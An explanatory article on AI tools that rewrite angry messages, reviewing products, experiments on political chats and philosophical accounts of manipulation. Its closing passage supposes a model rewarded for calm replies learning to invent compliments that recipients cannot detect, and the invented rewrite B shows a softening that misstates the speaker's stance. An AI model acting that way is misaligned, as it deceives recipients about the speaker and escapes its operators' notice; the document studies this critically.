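# When an AI rewriting someone's words to calm a conversation becomes manipulation

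## How AI rewriting of messages works, and whom it affects

AI rewriting of messages uses software, today usually a large language model, to change what one person writes or says to another before the recipient reads or hears it. Some forms, such as spelling correction and machine translation, are old and uncontroversial. Newer tools also change the tone, turning an angry or insulting message into a calmer one to keep the conversation going or to spare the recipient. Such tools already run in messaging apps, online games and call centres.

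Researchers group these tools under the name AI-mediated communication. Hancock, Naaman and Levy (2020), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, define it as communication between people in which a computational agent modifies, augments or generates messages for one of them to achieve a communicative goal. The definition requires a person at each end, so it excludes conversations with an assistant such as Siri. Hancock and colleagues also exclude ranking systems such as Facebook's news feed, which affect what people see but do not reword it. *From Content to Strategy* (2026) distinguishes AI-mediated communication from AI-guided communication, in which people ask an AI how to handle a difficult exchange, then write the messages themselves.

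People often ask AI to edit their text. According to the United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, users ask ChatGPT to modify text they supplied in two-thirds of writing requests. *ChatGPT really does offer mundane*, a blog post on ChatGPT use, puts editing or critiquing such text at 10.6 per cent of all messages. Both figures include essays and work documents as well as messages to other people, so they don't measure how often people use AI to soften an angry message.

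A rewriting tool involves three parties. The speaker types or says the message that the tool rewrites, and the recipient reads or hears the result. The operator is the platform, company or research team that runs the tool and sets its instructions. Hancock and colleagues describe the AI agent as working on behalf of a communicator, which makes the operator easy to overlook. But the operator decides when the tool steps in and what counts as a better message, and it has its own aims, such as keeping chat within a games company's rules or producing an effect that a research team can measure.

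An experiment in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2025, revised 2026) illustrates the operator's influence. Participants discussed controversial topics in small chat groups while a language model suggested messages to them. The researchers prompted the model to base its suggestions on the participant's own stance for some people, and to draw on the rest of the group's views as well for others. The two prompts led to different conversations, although participants in both cases decided whether to use the suggestions.

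### Rephrasing assistants

A rephrasing assistant offers the speaker alternative wordings before sending, and the speaker may take, edit or refuse them. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, built one for an experiment on conversations about gun control. It works in four steps:

1. The speaker writes a message and tries to send it.
2. The tool holds the message back and passes it to a language model, which returns three alternatives in random order. One restates the other person's point, one affirms that the other person may hold a different view, and one makes the message more polite.
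3. The speaker, who now has the original and the alternatives on the screen, picks one, edits one or sends the original.
4. The recipient gets whatever the speaker chose, and sees no other version.

Only the speaker can refuse the tool's suggestions. The tool activated at the first message longer than four words and at every other turn after that, so even a friendly message could bring up three suggestions.

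WhatsApp's *Get the Tone of Your Message Right with Private Writing Help* (2025) introduced an optional feature, off by default, that suggests rewrites in styles such as professional, funny or supportive. *WhatsApp launches AI Writing Help tool powered by Private Processing*, from the site WABetaInfo, explains that the tool cannot see a draft until the speaker asks for help by tapping a pencil icon. WhatsApp says that neither it nor its parent company Meta can read the draft or the suggestions. An operator can therefore run a rephrasing assistant without seeing the original, though it still chooses which styles to offer. Recipients never know that AI was involved, which WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp introduces AI Writing Help* presents as a convenience.

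*Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes showing people a kinder version of their message before they post it, which they could accept with one tap. The difficulties it lists include misread tone, the privacy of drafts and cultural bias in norms of civility.

### Automatic rewriting

Automatic rewriting takes the choice away from the speaker. The tool changes the message on its way out and does not ask each time.

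The games platform Roblox uses a mild form of AI rewriting, which it announced in *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026). When a filter catches a swear word in a player's message, an AI model rewrites the message in cleaner language, so "Hurry tf up!" might appear as "Hurry up!". The older system showed other players a row of hash signs instead. Everyone in the chat gets a notice that the text has changed, and the sender also sees which language broke the rules. The original still counts as a violation, and repeated violations bring the same penalties as before.

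The sender knows both versions, and the other players see the rewrite and the notice. Neither the sender nor the other players can approve or reject the rewrite before it appears, although Roblox plans to add more user controls later.

Roblox compares the rewrite with the hash signs that would otherwise replace the text, and by that standard the speaker gains because more of the meaning gets through. The comparison is less favourable when the recipient would otherwise have read the original in full. The effect on the speaker also depends on how much the tool changes. Roblox began with profanity, and cutting an abbreviated swear word from "Hurry up" removes very little of what the speaker meant. A tool that used the same technology to rewrite accusations, without being asked, would alter the speaker's message much more.

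Roblox's filter also doesn't fit neatly within the definition of AI-mediated communication, because it works on the speaker's message but enforces Roblox's standard.

### Incoming filters

An incoming filter sits on the recipient's side. It softens, summarises or withholds a message before the recipient reads or hears it.

SoftBank (2026), the Japanese telecoms company, sells call centres a voice-softening tool called SoftVoice. When a customer shouts, the system analyses features such as pitch and intensity and plays the worker a calmer voice speaking the same words. In SoftBank's tests, this cut an index of perceived anger by more than 30 per cent. GovTech's *How might an ‘emotion-canceling’ AI help call center workers?*, written while the tool was still in development, describes a toggle that lets the worker turn the softening on. The worker can therefore refuse it, but the caller has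 no such switch. SoftBank stresses that the content of the complaint stays intact. The words do, but the worker hears less of the customer's anger, which may be part of what the customer wants the company to know.

*ProxyLLM* (2024) applies the idea to written complaints. A browser extension finds text on the support agent's screen that looks harmful, hides it and sends it to a server. If a quick sentiment check flags the text, a language model restyles it, and the new version replaces the original on the screen. The agent can adjust the prompt used for the restyling.

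A filter can also let its user see the original. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2025) presents DIY-MOD, a browser extension for people who are distressed by ordinary posts, such as someone with an eating disorder who keeps seeing pictures of food. Users describe in plain language what they want to avoid. The extension catches matching posts before they appear, and a model predicts which kinds of change would suit that user. The system then generates a few candidates, scores them and shows the best. For text, it may blur a phrase, rewrite a passage or cover the whole block with a warning. A badge marks every altered post, and the user can click through a warning to see what it covers. The post stays the same for everyone else, including its author, who has no part in the decision.

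The designs differ in who can catch a mistake. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) makes a related point about AI agents in general. When an agent composes for someone, it works under settings that person never inspects. When it relays messages between two parties, nobody in the chain can notice an earlier error. A speaker with a rephrasing assistant can compare the original and the rewrite before sending, while a Roblox player can compare them only afterward. With an incoming filter, the speaker knows only the original and the recipient may know only the rewrite, so each can go on answering a message the other never saw. The taxonomy also warns that an evaluation that measured only people's satisfaction with the exchange would score such different failures alike.

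In all three designs, the message is still from one person to another. The AI mediator in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) instead writes a joint statement for a whole group, based on its members' opinions and critiques. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an intermediate case, in which an AI paraphrases a dissenting member's view and posts it as the AI's own. This protects the dissenter but hides whose view it is.

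### One angry message and two rewrites

Take an invented message from an argument about gun control, which will serve as the example message from now on:

> You people care more about guns than dead kids. Ban them.

A tool might turn it into rewrite A:

> I think gun owners put guns ahead of children's lives, and I want guns banned.

Or into rewrite B:

> I can see you care a lot about this. Maybe we could look at gun safety together.

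Both are calmer than the original. Explaining how each changes it requires an account of what a message contains besides its words. Philosophers who study speech acts, the things people do by speaking, distinguish the content of an utterance from its force, which is what the speaker is doing with that content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which could be a prediction, an order or a threat. The article divides force into several parts, including the aim of the act and its strength. An assertion aims to describe how things are, while a promise commits the speaker to doing something. Asking and insisting share an aim, but insisting is stronger.

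It helps to split the intent behind an angry message into five parts: the claim, the side the speaker takes in the dispute, how strongly they express themselves, the demand, and the attitude shown to the recipient.

| Component | Example message | Rewrite A | Rewrite B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The other camp values guns above dead children | Keeps it, in milder words | Drops it |
| Side | For a ban | Keeps it | Gives no sign of it |
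| Strength | A flat assertion and a flat order | Lowers it: "I think", "I want" | Lowers it much further: "maybe", "could" |
| Demand | Ban guns | Keeps it, as a wish | Drops it for a joint look at gun safety |
| Attitude to the recipient | Contempt | Blame, with little of the contempt | Warmth |
| Additions | | Names gun owners as the target | An acknowledgement and an offer to cooperate |

Rewrite A changes the original in three ways. "You people" becomes "gun owners", which is a guess, because plenty of people oppose a ban without owning a gun. "Dead kids" becomes "children's lives", which is less brutal. The order "Ban them" becomes a wish. Someone who reads A still knows what the speaker accuses gun owners of and what the speaker wants done, and can answer both points.

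Rewrite B drops both points. The speaker's remark about what the recipient cares about was an accusation, but B keeps the verb "care" and turns the remark into a compliment the speaker never made. B's second sentence replaces a ban with "gun safety", a phrase that also covers locked cabinets and training courses, which an opponent of any ban could support. A reader could not tell from B which side its author was on.

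A tool could plausibly produce B. Argyle and colleagues give "I can see you care a lot about this issue" as an example of affirming another person's view. Their participants saw such a line before it was sent and could reject it, so a speaker who sent it had at least chosen to say it. If a tool sent B automatically, the recipient would credit the speaker with a courtesy the speaker had not offered.

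The fidelity of a rewrite is how much of the speaker's intent it keeps and how little it adds. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh use the narrower term semantic fidelity for faithfulness to the original's intended meaning, and they also check for both additions and losses. A does far better than B by either standard, but B is probably better at calming people down. A recipient may find A nearly as wounding as the original, and an operator that measured only the mood of the conversation would have reason to prefer B.

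### What a builder has to decide

Anyone who builds or judges such a tool faces seven questions, and the answer to one often limits the answers to the next.

1. What good does softening do, to whom, and for how long?
2. When does a rewrite help two people talk, and when is it manipulation, in the sense of influence that goes around a person's judgement instead of through it?
3. What must the speaker agree to, and does one agreement cover every later message? The matter is delicate where a bad message can have lasting consequences, as in apps that separated parents use to arrange their children's care.
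4. What must the recipient know: that an AI was involved, what it changed, or the original words?
5. Whose civility standard applies? That is the rule, written or implied, by which a tool decides that a message needs softening and what counts as softer.
6. How can anyone check that the speaker's claim, side, strength, demand and attitude came through?
7. How can developers train a model to produce something closer to A than to B, when B is the more pleasant to read?

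## What experiments show rewriting does to political conversations

The main evidence that rewriting can improve a political conversation comes from the gun-control experiment that Argyle and colleagues ran in the United States in October 2022. Their rephrasing assistant made recipients feel somewhat better understood and a little more willing to let opponents argue their case. It did not change views on guns more than an ordinary chat did, and the researchers did not detect the benefits nearly three months later. Later experiments with newer models found harms as well as benefits, but most tested tools that suggest new messages or comment on drafts.

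### The gun-control experiment

The 1,574 participants came from a survey firm's nationally diverse sample. The researchers asked them whether gun laws should be stricter, were about right or should be less strict, and paired people who wanted stricter laws with people who did not. They then randomly assigned each pair either to chat unaided or to have one person use the assistant. This gave them three groups to compare: 530 people in unaided chats, 521 people who used the assistant, and the 523 partners of those users.

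The assistant ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI model now long outdated. An earlier version of the article, *AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2023), includes the examples that the researchers gave the model. In one, a supporter of gun control asks an opponent who likes hunting whether they would make innocent children suffer for their gun. In the politer version, the supporter says that they themselves are "not willing to make innocent children pay the price for gun ownership". The restating version first acknowledges that the opponent wants to keep guns from criminals and mentions the hunting. It then argues for fewer guns and asks what the opponent thinks.

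The assistant could remove an accusation or add signs of listening. Of the suggestions that users accepted, 40 per cent were more polite versions, 30 per cent restated the partner's point and 30 per cent affirmed the partner's right to a different view. Because users picked whichever suggestions they liked, the experiment cannot separate the effect of removing harshness from the effect of adding acknowledgement.

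On individual questions scored from 0 to 1, Argyle and colleagues found that partners averaged 0.68 for feeling heard and understood, compared with 0.64 in unaided chats, and 0.80 for being able to communicate their values and beliefs, compared with 0.76. But partners found the chat just as stressful as people in unaided chats did and reported almost as much disrespect, so acknowledgement may have mattered more than the removal of insults.

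However, the conversations contained few insults to remove. None was very toxic, and the accepted rewordings scored only 0.02 lower than the originals on an automated toxicity scale from 0 to 1. Most participants were reasonably polite to a stranger in a paid study, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of rewording a message as hostile as the example.

### How large the benefit was

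Argyle and colleagues measured conversation quality, by which they meant how much people felt that their partner had understood and respected them. They also measured democratic reciprocity, a term from political theory for the willingness to grant opponents the same right to hold and argue for their views that one wants for oneself. Participants rated statements such as "I respect the opinions of people who disagree with me on gun regulation."

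Among people whose chats were long enough for at least one set of suggestions, partners scored about 4 percentage points higher on conversation quality and 2.5 points higher on reciprocity than people in unaided chats. In full-length chats, which had four sets of suggestions, partners' reciprocity scores were about 6 points higher.

The users themselves did not report better conversations. The researchers find this unsurprising, since the suggestions aimed to make the other person feel understood and nothing prompted the partner to do the same. Users did score higher on reciprocity than people in unaided chats, by nearly as much as the partners did. This result is less certain because a more conservative analysis in the earlier version found no comparable effect on users.

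Only 698 participants, or 44 per cent, were in full-length chats. The others left early, or their partner did. People who stay tend to be enjoying the conversation more, even without the assistant. In unaided chats, average conversation quality was 0.71 for everyone and 0.77 for those who stayed to the end, a larger difference than any the assistant made. If the researchers had compared long assisted chats with all unaided ones, they would have overstated the assistant's effect.

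Argyle and colleagues avoided this by sorting the unaided chats in the same way, according to how many sets of suggestions would have appeared if the assistant had been on. They could then compare a partner in a chat with four sets to someone in an unaided chat of the same length. The comparison is fair as long as the assistant does not affect who stays in the chat. They found that assisted and unaided chats were equally long on average, which is reassuring, but an assistant could drive away one kind of person and keep another without changing the average.

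The result for everyone assigned to each group does not depend on this assumption, because it keeps the random groups intact. The earlier version reports this result in full. Its measures differ slightly from those in the final article, with seven questions on quality and an index of "divisiveness" that includes how warmly people feel towards each side. Each difference in the table is the partners' average minus the average in unaided chats, on a scale from 0 to 1. Lower divisiveness scores are better. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the assistant had no effect.

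| Chats included | Quality | p | Divisiveness | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone assigned | +0.02 | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.12 |
| At least one set of suggestions | +0.03 | under 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.02 |
| At least two | +0.02 | 0.08 | −0.04 | under 0.01 |
| At least three | +0.03 | 0.03 | −0.05 | under 0.01 |
| Four (full length) | +0.04 | 0.01 | −0.07 | under 0.01 |

Among everyone assigned, quality rises by 2 points, which is only just statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level, and the fall in divisiveness is not significant. This row includes people whose chat ended before any suggestion appeared, so it understates the effect on people who received suggestions. It is still probably the best guide for an operator deciding whether to switch such a tool on, since real users will also leave early.

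The gain in quality is about the same for short and long chats, but the fall in divisiveness is steadily larger in longer chats. The researchers take this to mean that more exposure produces a larger effect. That could be right, but the rows contain different people, and those willing to argue about guns with a stranger until the end may just respond better to a courteous opponent. The effects also seemed largest where partners disagreed most at the start, although the researchers are less sure of that finding.

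The effects did not last. Nearly three months later, 80 per cent of the original participants answered the questions about their opponents again, and those whose chats had included the assistant were no less divisive than the rest. The researchers had expected this after one short conversation. They think lasting effects would require continued use, which the experiment did not test.

Views on gun policy shifted slightly in all three groups, and they shifted no more with the assistant than without it. Argyle and colleagues take this as reassurance that the tool did not manipulate anyone.

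### A count that does not add up

According to the article, the assistant made 2,742 suggestions and users accepted 1,798 of them, about two-thirds. But the analysis of tone covers "all 899 original messages replaced by a rephrasing", exactly half the number accepted. The appendix to the earlier version repeats the larger totals without explaining the difference.

The same appendix provides figures for estimating the true number. It records 448 users in chats with at least one set of suggestions, 343 with at least two, 280 with at least three and 233 with four. These add up to 1,304 sets, close to half of 2,742. The most likely explanation is that the larger totals count everything twice, perhaps once for each person in the chat, though Argyle and colleagues do not confirm this.

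If it is correct, the acceptance rate is still two-thirds, and the survey results stand because they do not use these counts. But it would mean the intervention was smaller. With 899 accepted rewordings in about 520 assisted chats, the average partner read fewer than two altered messages, which makes effects of a few points look more respectable.

### What the two partners knew

The users took a short tutorial on how to receive suggestions and choose between them, but their partners did not. Everyone had signed a consent form saying that some participants might receive suggestions about their messages, but neither the form nor the tutorial mentioned AI. Partners therefore could not have known that the person they were talking to was getting suggestions, which messages had changed, or that a language model had written the new wording.

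This limits how well the results can predict the effects of a commercial tool. Argyle and colleagues say that rewriting may benefit only people who don't know GPT-3 is involved, and they warn that widespread awareness combined with distrust of AI could weaken the effect. A commercial tool would operate under those conditions. Someone who reads "I can see you care a lot about this" and knows that half the people on the platform can produce such sentences with a button may well feel less understood than a participant did in 2022.

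### Suggestions that keep groups mixed

Participants in the gun-control experiment could not choose whom they talked to, but people in most online discussions can, and they can leave when a discussion becomes unpleasant. Huq and colleagues studied how AI suggestions affect those choices. They built on *Relational AI* (2025) by Claggett, Kraut and Shirado, which proposed that an assistant should consider the perspectives of the people its user is addressing as well as what the user wants to say.

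The experiment had 711 participants in 80 sessions. In each session, groups of three or four people discussed a controversial topic for four three-minute rounds. After every round they could stay in their group, join another or start a new one. Whenever someone posted a message, OpenAI's GPT-4o offered a new suggestion for what to say, based on participants' answers to a survey about the topic. The model never received their drafts, unlike the gun-control assistant, which reworded what people had already written.

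There were four conditions, with 20 sessions each:

- **No assistance.** Participants wrote everything themselves.
- **Individual suggestions.** The prompt told the model to "reinforce the participant's stance (even if it is divisive)" and not to seek compromise.
- **Relational suggestions.** The prompt, which also included the rest of the group's stances, told the model to acknowledge their points, look for common ground and sound cooperative while staying consistent with the participant's own view.
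- **Written instruction.** Participants got no suggestions. A line on the screen asked them to do for themselves what the relational prompt asked of the model.

The main outcome was segregation, or how far people ended up in groups with others who agreed with them. Huq and colleagues measured it as the correlation between the opinions of people who share a group, from −1 to 1, where higher values mean more segregation. With relational suggestions, segregation fell by an average of 0.135 over the session, while without assistance it stayed level or rose slightly. Individual suggestions did not change segregation significantly, but they made the distance in opinion between groups grow faster. The written instruction had no detectable effect on segregation.

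Only 6.4 per cent of participants changed their stance during the session. About a third changed groups after each round, with no significant difference between the AI conditions and no assistance, but which groups they moved to did differ.

Huq and colleagues think friendlier conversation explains the result. In unaided groups, people wrote less positive messages the further their views were from the rest of the group's, and relational suggestions nearly removed this difference. Groups that exchanged many positive messages also tended to become more mixed in the next round. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than for the overall effect, because the researchers randomly assigned the suggestions but not the friendliness. They also measured friendliness with software that scores the emotional tone of words, and the relational prompt had asked for a cooperative tone.

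A written instruction to be civil made messages slightly more positive, though much less so than the suggestions did. The researchers added the instruction condition in May 2026, after running the main experiment in July and August 2025. Participants were therefore not randomly assigned to receive suggestions or instructions, which weakens the comparison.

The AI wrote 45.1 per cent of the messages in the individual condition and 37.0 per cent in the relational one. Participants sent 96.3 per cent of the suggestions they adopted unchanged. Editing was also rare in the gun-control experiment, where Argyle and colleagues counted only nine suggestions that users had edited. People seem to accept or reject suggestions whole, so the right to edit protects the speaker less than it appears to. Whatever an operator's prompt adds to a message will usually reach the recipient as the model wrote it.

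Use was also very uneven. A quarter of the participants with relational suggestions never sent one, while those who relied on them most posted more messages overall. A few heavy users can therefore shape the tone of a group's conversation. The suggestions also seem to affect what people write unaided, since the messages that participants with relational suggestions wrote themselves were more positive than those of people without assistance. Argyle and colleagues had similarly found that after the assistant first intervened, toxicity, threats and insults declined in the messages it had not reworded, with no significant change in unaided chats. However, they tested the change within each set of chats separately, which is weaker evidence than comparing the two directly.

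Huq and colleagues do not treat mixed groups as good in themselves. Someone may be better off leaving if staying exposes them to harassment, and a tool that keeps the conversation pleasant could delay their leaving.

### When AI help makes a discussion worse

Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) got much less encouraging results in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*. They put 680 Americans into groups of five to discuss cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income on a mock social media platform. Some groups had no AI, and the others had one of four tools: a chatbot to consult, conversation starters, ready-made replies, or feedback on a draft comment.

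All four tools made comments longer, and participants on average were inclined to use such a tool if a real platform offered it. The study found no measurable benefit for readers. They gave more "Dislike" reactions with every tool, and they rated comments as less informative and of lower quality in the groups with the chatbot or the conversation starters. Participants also rated the replies to their own comments lower with every tool except the ready-made replies. Møller and colleagues report that once someone had used AI in a thread, the conversation that followed was worse even among people who were not using it.

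Draft feedback is the closest of the four to a rephrasing assistant, since the speaker writes something first and then decides how to use the AI's response. It did not significantly lower readers' ratings of comments in general, but replies scored worse and dislikes went up. The share of fellow participants whom people saw as having similar values rose, though, from 33.9 to 42.5 per cent. Speakers often used the feedback to argue better. In the political discussion they most often changed the argument, while in the discussion of pets they left the draft unchanged in 41.7 per cent of cases.

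The tools' different purposes could account for part of the gap between these results and those of the gun-control experiment. The gun-control assistant was meant only to make the partner feel understood, and it used techniques that earlier research on listening had supported. The tools that Møller and colleagues tested helped people produce comments, and people produced more of them. Several participants complained that the AI's text was generic or impersonal.

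Participants in the AI groups also knew that others might be using AI, because everyone had the same tool on the screen. They guessed that roughly 38 to 44 per cent of the others were using AI, against 14 per cent in groups without the tool. The partners in the gun-control experiment didn't suspect AI use. Neither experiment varied what recipients knew while keeping the tool the same, so the results don't show how much of the damage came from the text and how much from knowing that AI might be involved.

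AI help may also make a message feel less like the speaker's own. *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (2026) studied counterspeech, meaning replies that challenge harmful posts. People who wrote with AI considered their messages more effective than people who wrote alone did, but felt that the tone was less authentically theirs. Only unguided co-writing with the AI significantly reduced their sense that the thoughts were their own.

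### Softer words or second thoughts

The experiments so far have focused on fixing tone. *Beyond argumentation*, a Stanford working paper, reports two experiments with 5,000 participants in total. In the first, some participants had a Socratic dialogue with an AI that prompted them to explain the arguments for their position. Others used AI to help regulate their emotions, used AI to correct their grammar, or wrote reflectively without AI. Participants with extreme views on gun restrictions related to mental health moderated those views more after the Socratic dialogue than in the other conditions.

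The second experiment compared the dialogue with grammar correction on the topics of abortion, handgun regulation and voter identification. Again, people with extreme views moderated them. They also donated more across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments. The effect was largest for abortion. Transcripts suggest that people gave more thought to other perspectives, but not that their arguments improved. Some of the effects lasted a month, whereas those in the gun-control experiment faded completely.

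This fits what Argyle and colleagues found. Their assistant reworded messages without changing people's policy views, while an AI that worked on people's reasoning did change them. An operator who wants people to treat each other better has some reason to work on tone, and one who wants them to reconsider their views has more reason to ask them questions. A tool that reliably changes political opinions also needs closer scrutiny than one that does not. The grammar and emotion conditions served mainly as comparisons, and these results do not measure whether those conditions made anyone's conversation partner feel understood.

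Other recent work also focuses on the substance of political conversations rather than their civility. *Beyond Moderation*, another Stanford working paper, tests a format in which an AI drafts possible consensus statements during a discussion and participants vote on them. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), Americans discussed politics with a chatbot that either represented their own party but disagreed with them, or represented the other party but agreed with them. These conversations reduced polarisation, and the benefit came from what the chatbot argued. Neither study replicates the gun-control experiment.

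### Where the evidence stops

The newer experiments change too many things at once to count as replications of the gun-control study. A replication would repeat that study's design with a current model, on another topic and in another country. The newer political experiments all involve American issues or American participants, and most pair or group strangers who will never meet again. A 2026 model would probably write smoother rewordings than GPT-3 did, but it is an open question whether partners would then feel better understood or just recognize the AI's style.

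Some evidence from outside politics suggests that a message can be softened without losing its point. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes an experiment in which 200 people compared replies telling someone that they were in the wrong. Each pair contained an original reply, written by a person or a model, and a rewrite that kept the verdict but was more receptive, meaning that it engaged more openly with the other person's view. The authors conclude that people see receptiveness as valuable in this setting. This is encouraging for a rewrite like A, which keeps the accusation and the demand. But the participants were judging replies to someone else, and a person who has just been told that they are in the wrong may react differently.

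In all the conversation experiments, speakers decided what to send. Users of the gun-control assistant turned down about a third of its suggestions, whereas an automatic tool would have sent a rewording every time. The refused suggestions may have been the worst ones, and if so, automatic rewriting would have a smaller average effect than the 2 to 4 points that partners gained. The experiments don't measure the effect of automatic rewriting or of filters that reword incoming messages.

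The experiments asked recipients whether they felt understood and respected, but did not check whether the recipients had formed an accurate picture of the other person. *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (Chen and Chen, 2026) shows why this matters by examining what happens to signs of hostility, rudeness and distress when a language model polishes a message. For each tenth of a message that the model rewrites, a reader loses 9.7 per cent of the information about how toxic it was and 7.8 per cent of the information about how polite it was. The reader loses less than 1 per cent of the information about each of irony, empathy, sentiment and topic.

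The lost toxicity signal is hard to recover, because polishing turns mildly dismissive and openly hostile messages into nearly the same text. Even a reader retrained on polished messages recovered only 39 per cent of the signal. When half of the senders polished their messages, a ranking by toxicity found hostile senders 73 per cent of the time if they wrote unaided and 6 per cent of the time if they used the tool.

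The concern also applies to political chats, although Chen and Chen did not study them and their tool made prose generally courteous, whereas the gun-control assistant followed three listening techniques. Someone who leaves a chat with more respect for opponents may have talked to a respectful opponent, or to a contemptuous one who accepted the assistant's rewording. Mistaking contempt for respect does little harm between strangers who talk once about gun laws, but it does more when the recipient has to decide whether to trust the speaker again, as colleagues, neighbours and separated parents do.

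## How to tell help from manipulation

The same rewrite can help the person who sends a message and manipulate the person who reads it. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, but by most of their accounts a rewriting tool is at risk of it because it can leave the recipient with a false picture of the speaker and no reason to doubt it. Rewrite B does this whenever the speaker doesn't mean the kind words. Rewrite A does it much less, because it keeps the accusation and the demand. Anyone judging such a tool therefore has to assess its effects on the speaker and the recipient separately.

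The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in 2026, separates the question of which influences are manipulative from the question of when manipulation is wrong. An interrogator who tricks a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is has manipulated her, but few people would blame him. Calling a rewrite manipulative is a serious charge, but an operator may still be able to justify the rewrite.

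### What philosophers mean by manipulation

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, an influential paper in digital ethics, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. They count influence as covert if people are not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it.

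The partners in the gun-control experiment meet the first condition, since nobody told them about the assistant. It is less clear that they meet the second, because inferring a kind writer from a kind sentence is ordinary and usually sound, so it seems odd to call it a weakness. Posner's description in *The Law, Economics, and Psychology of Manipulation* fits better. His manipulator notices that the other person is relying on a wrong assumption and doesn't correct it, or expects them to draw a wrong conclusion and takes advantage of that.

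The best counterexample to the hidden-influence account is a guilt trip. *(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) uses an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Mike doesn't want his adult daughter Janice to visit New York, so he tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear. She feels guilty and cancels. Mike has manipulated Janice even if she sees exactly what he is doing.

Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to be hidden, it stops being manipulation as soon as the target notices it. Suppose an operator uses an AI to soften the same message for two recipients, and only one recognises the AI's style. On the hidden-influence account, the operator manipulated only the recipient who didn't notice, although it treated both the same way. The natural remedy would then be to train recipients to spot rewrites, even though the operator is the one who should change.

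In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2015) counts an influence as manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. The word "sufficiently" makes manipulation a matter of degree and keeps the definition from covering a good friend who describes an option in a cheerful voice. People who have been manipulated often feel used once they learn the full story, so a rough check for a builder is to ask how the recipient would react to seeing the original.

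On this account, an operator's purpose matters. Sunstein does not consider putting someone in a good mood, for instance by taking them to lunch, to be manipulation unless the aim is to influence a choice. So an operator that softens insults only to spare people distress is less likely to be manipulating them than one that does it to keep them on the platform or to make them accept a settlement.

Sunstein raises the hardest cases for his account in a footnote. Some judgements are properly automatic, such as an immediate liking for a food or a person, and someone could alter them by association alone. That might be manipulation even though nobody expected the target to deliberate. Sunstein leaves this problem open. It is serious for rewriting tools because they change tone, and readers usually sense hostility at once, without weighing evidence.

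Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers that one person can adjust in another, each with an ideal setting:

- Beliefs should be true, and the ones a person attends to should be relevant.
- Desires should match what the person thinks there is most reason to do.
- Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it.

A person acts manipulatively when they try to move someone away from these ideals. In one of his examples, Mary has to cancel a picnic with Peter and Paul. Some disappointment would be reasonable, but Paul dislikes Mary and tries to make Peter angry with her.

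An operator that sends B instead of the example message does the opposite of what Paul did, but it is wrong for the same reason. The recipient ends up believing something false about the speaker and feeling a warmth that the situation doesn't justify.

A is easier to defend than B. Noggle allows people to influence each other by non-rational means if they are trying to move the other person closer to the ideal. He calls this "non-rational counselling", and an example is describing starving children vividly so that a listener feels as sad as the facts deserve. An insult can take up all of a reader's attention, so an operator that removes it to let the reader think about the accusation and the proposed ban could claim to be counselling. B can't be defended this way because it removes what the reader needed to think about.

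Noggle defines the ideal by what the influencer believes. His hardest case is an advertiser who uses imagery instead of argument but truly believes in the product. On his account this advertiser isn't a manipulator, and Noggle accepts that result. It is awkward for rewriting, because an operator convinced that everyone who shouts is really asking for friendship could send B every time without counting as a manipulator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers avoid this problem by asking whether the belief or emotion really is faulty, whatever the influencer thinks.

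Tactics such as nagging are also hard to explain as trickery. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle now argues that they work by getting people to act against their own better judgement, which is also a mistake. A tool that holds up every other message to offer the speaker three nicer versions might eventually wear them down in this way, without telling them anything false.

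Klenk himself proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it shows that person any reasons they may have for doing so. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) replaces "careless" with "indifferent", since manipulators often plan with great care. It also drops the need for an intention, so a system counts as manipulative if its function is to produce some effect and nothing in its design aims to reveal reasons. Klenk's example is YouTube's "watch next" feature, which he describes as optimising for a goal without regard to whether a video gives the viewer a reason to watch it.

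This account applies most directly to AI, and it suggests asking an operator whether it would still use rewrites that calmed people just as well but no longer let them see what the speaker wanted and why. An operator that would is indifferent in Klenk's sense, even when its rewrites happen to produce A. Klenk accepts a similar verdict on a politician who uses good arguments only because they win votes.

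The objection to Klenk's test is that so much else would count as manipulation. Klenk concedes that a great many sales would, because sellers seldom aim to show buyers what reasons they have, but he replies that manipulation in his sense isn't always wrong. His reply is consistent, but it means that an operator who fails the test learns only that the tool needs a justification.

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Carroll, Chan, Ashton and Krueger also wrote about systems whose designers never meant to manipulate anyone. They found that definitions of manipulation depend on four things: whether the system has an incentive to change people, whether it acts as if it intends to, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm. Their own definition uses only the first three. A model that developers reward for calm replies has an incentive to change how recipients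 feel. If it learned that invented compliments lead to calm replies, and recipients couldn't tell the compliments were invented, it would come close to meeting the definition even if nobody had asked it to invent anything.

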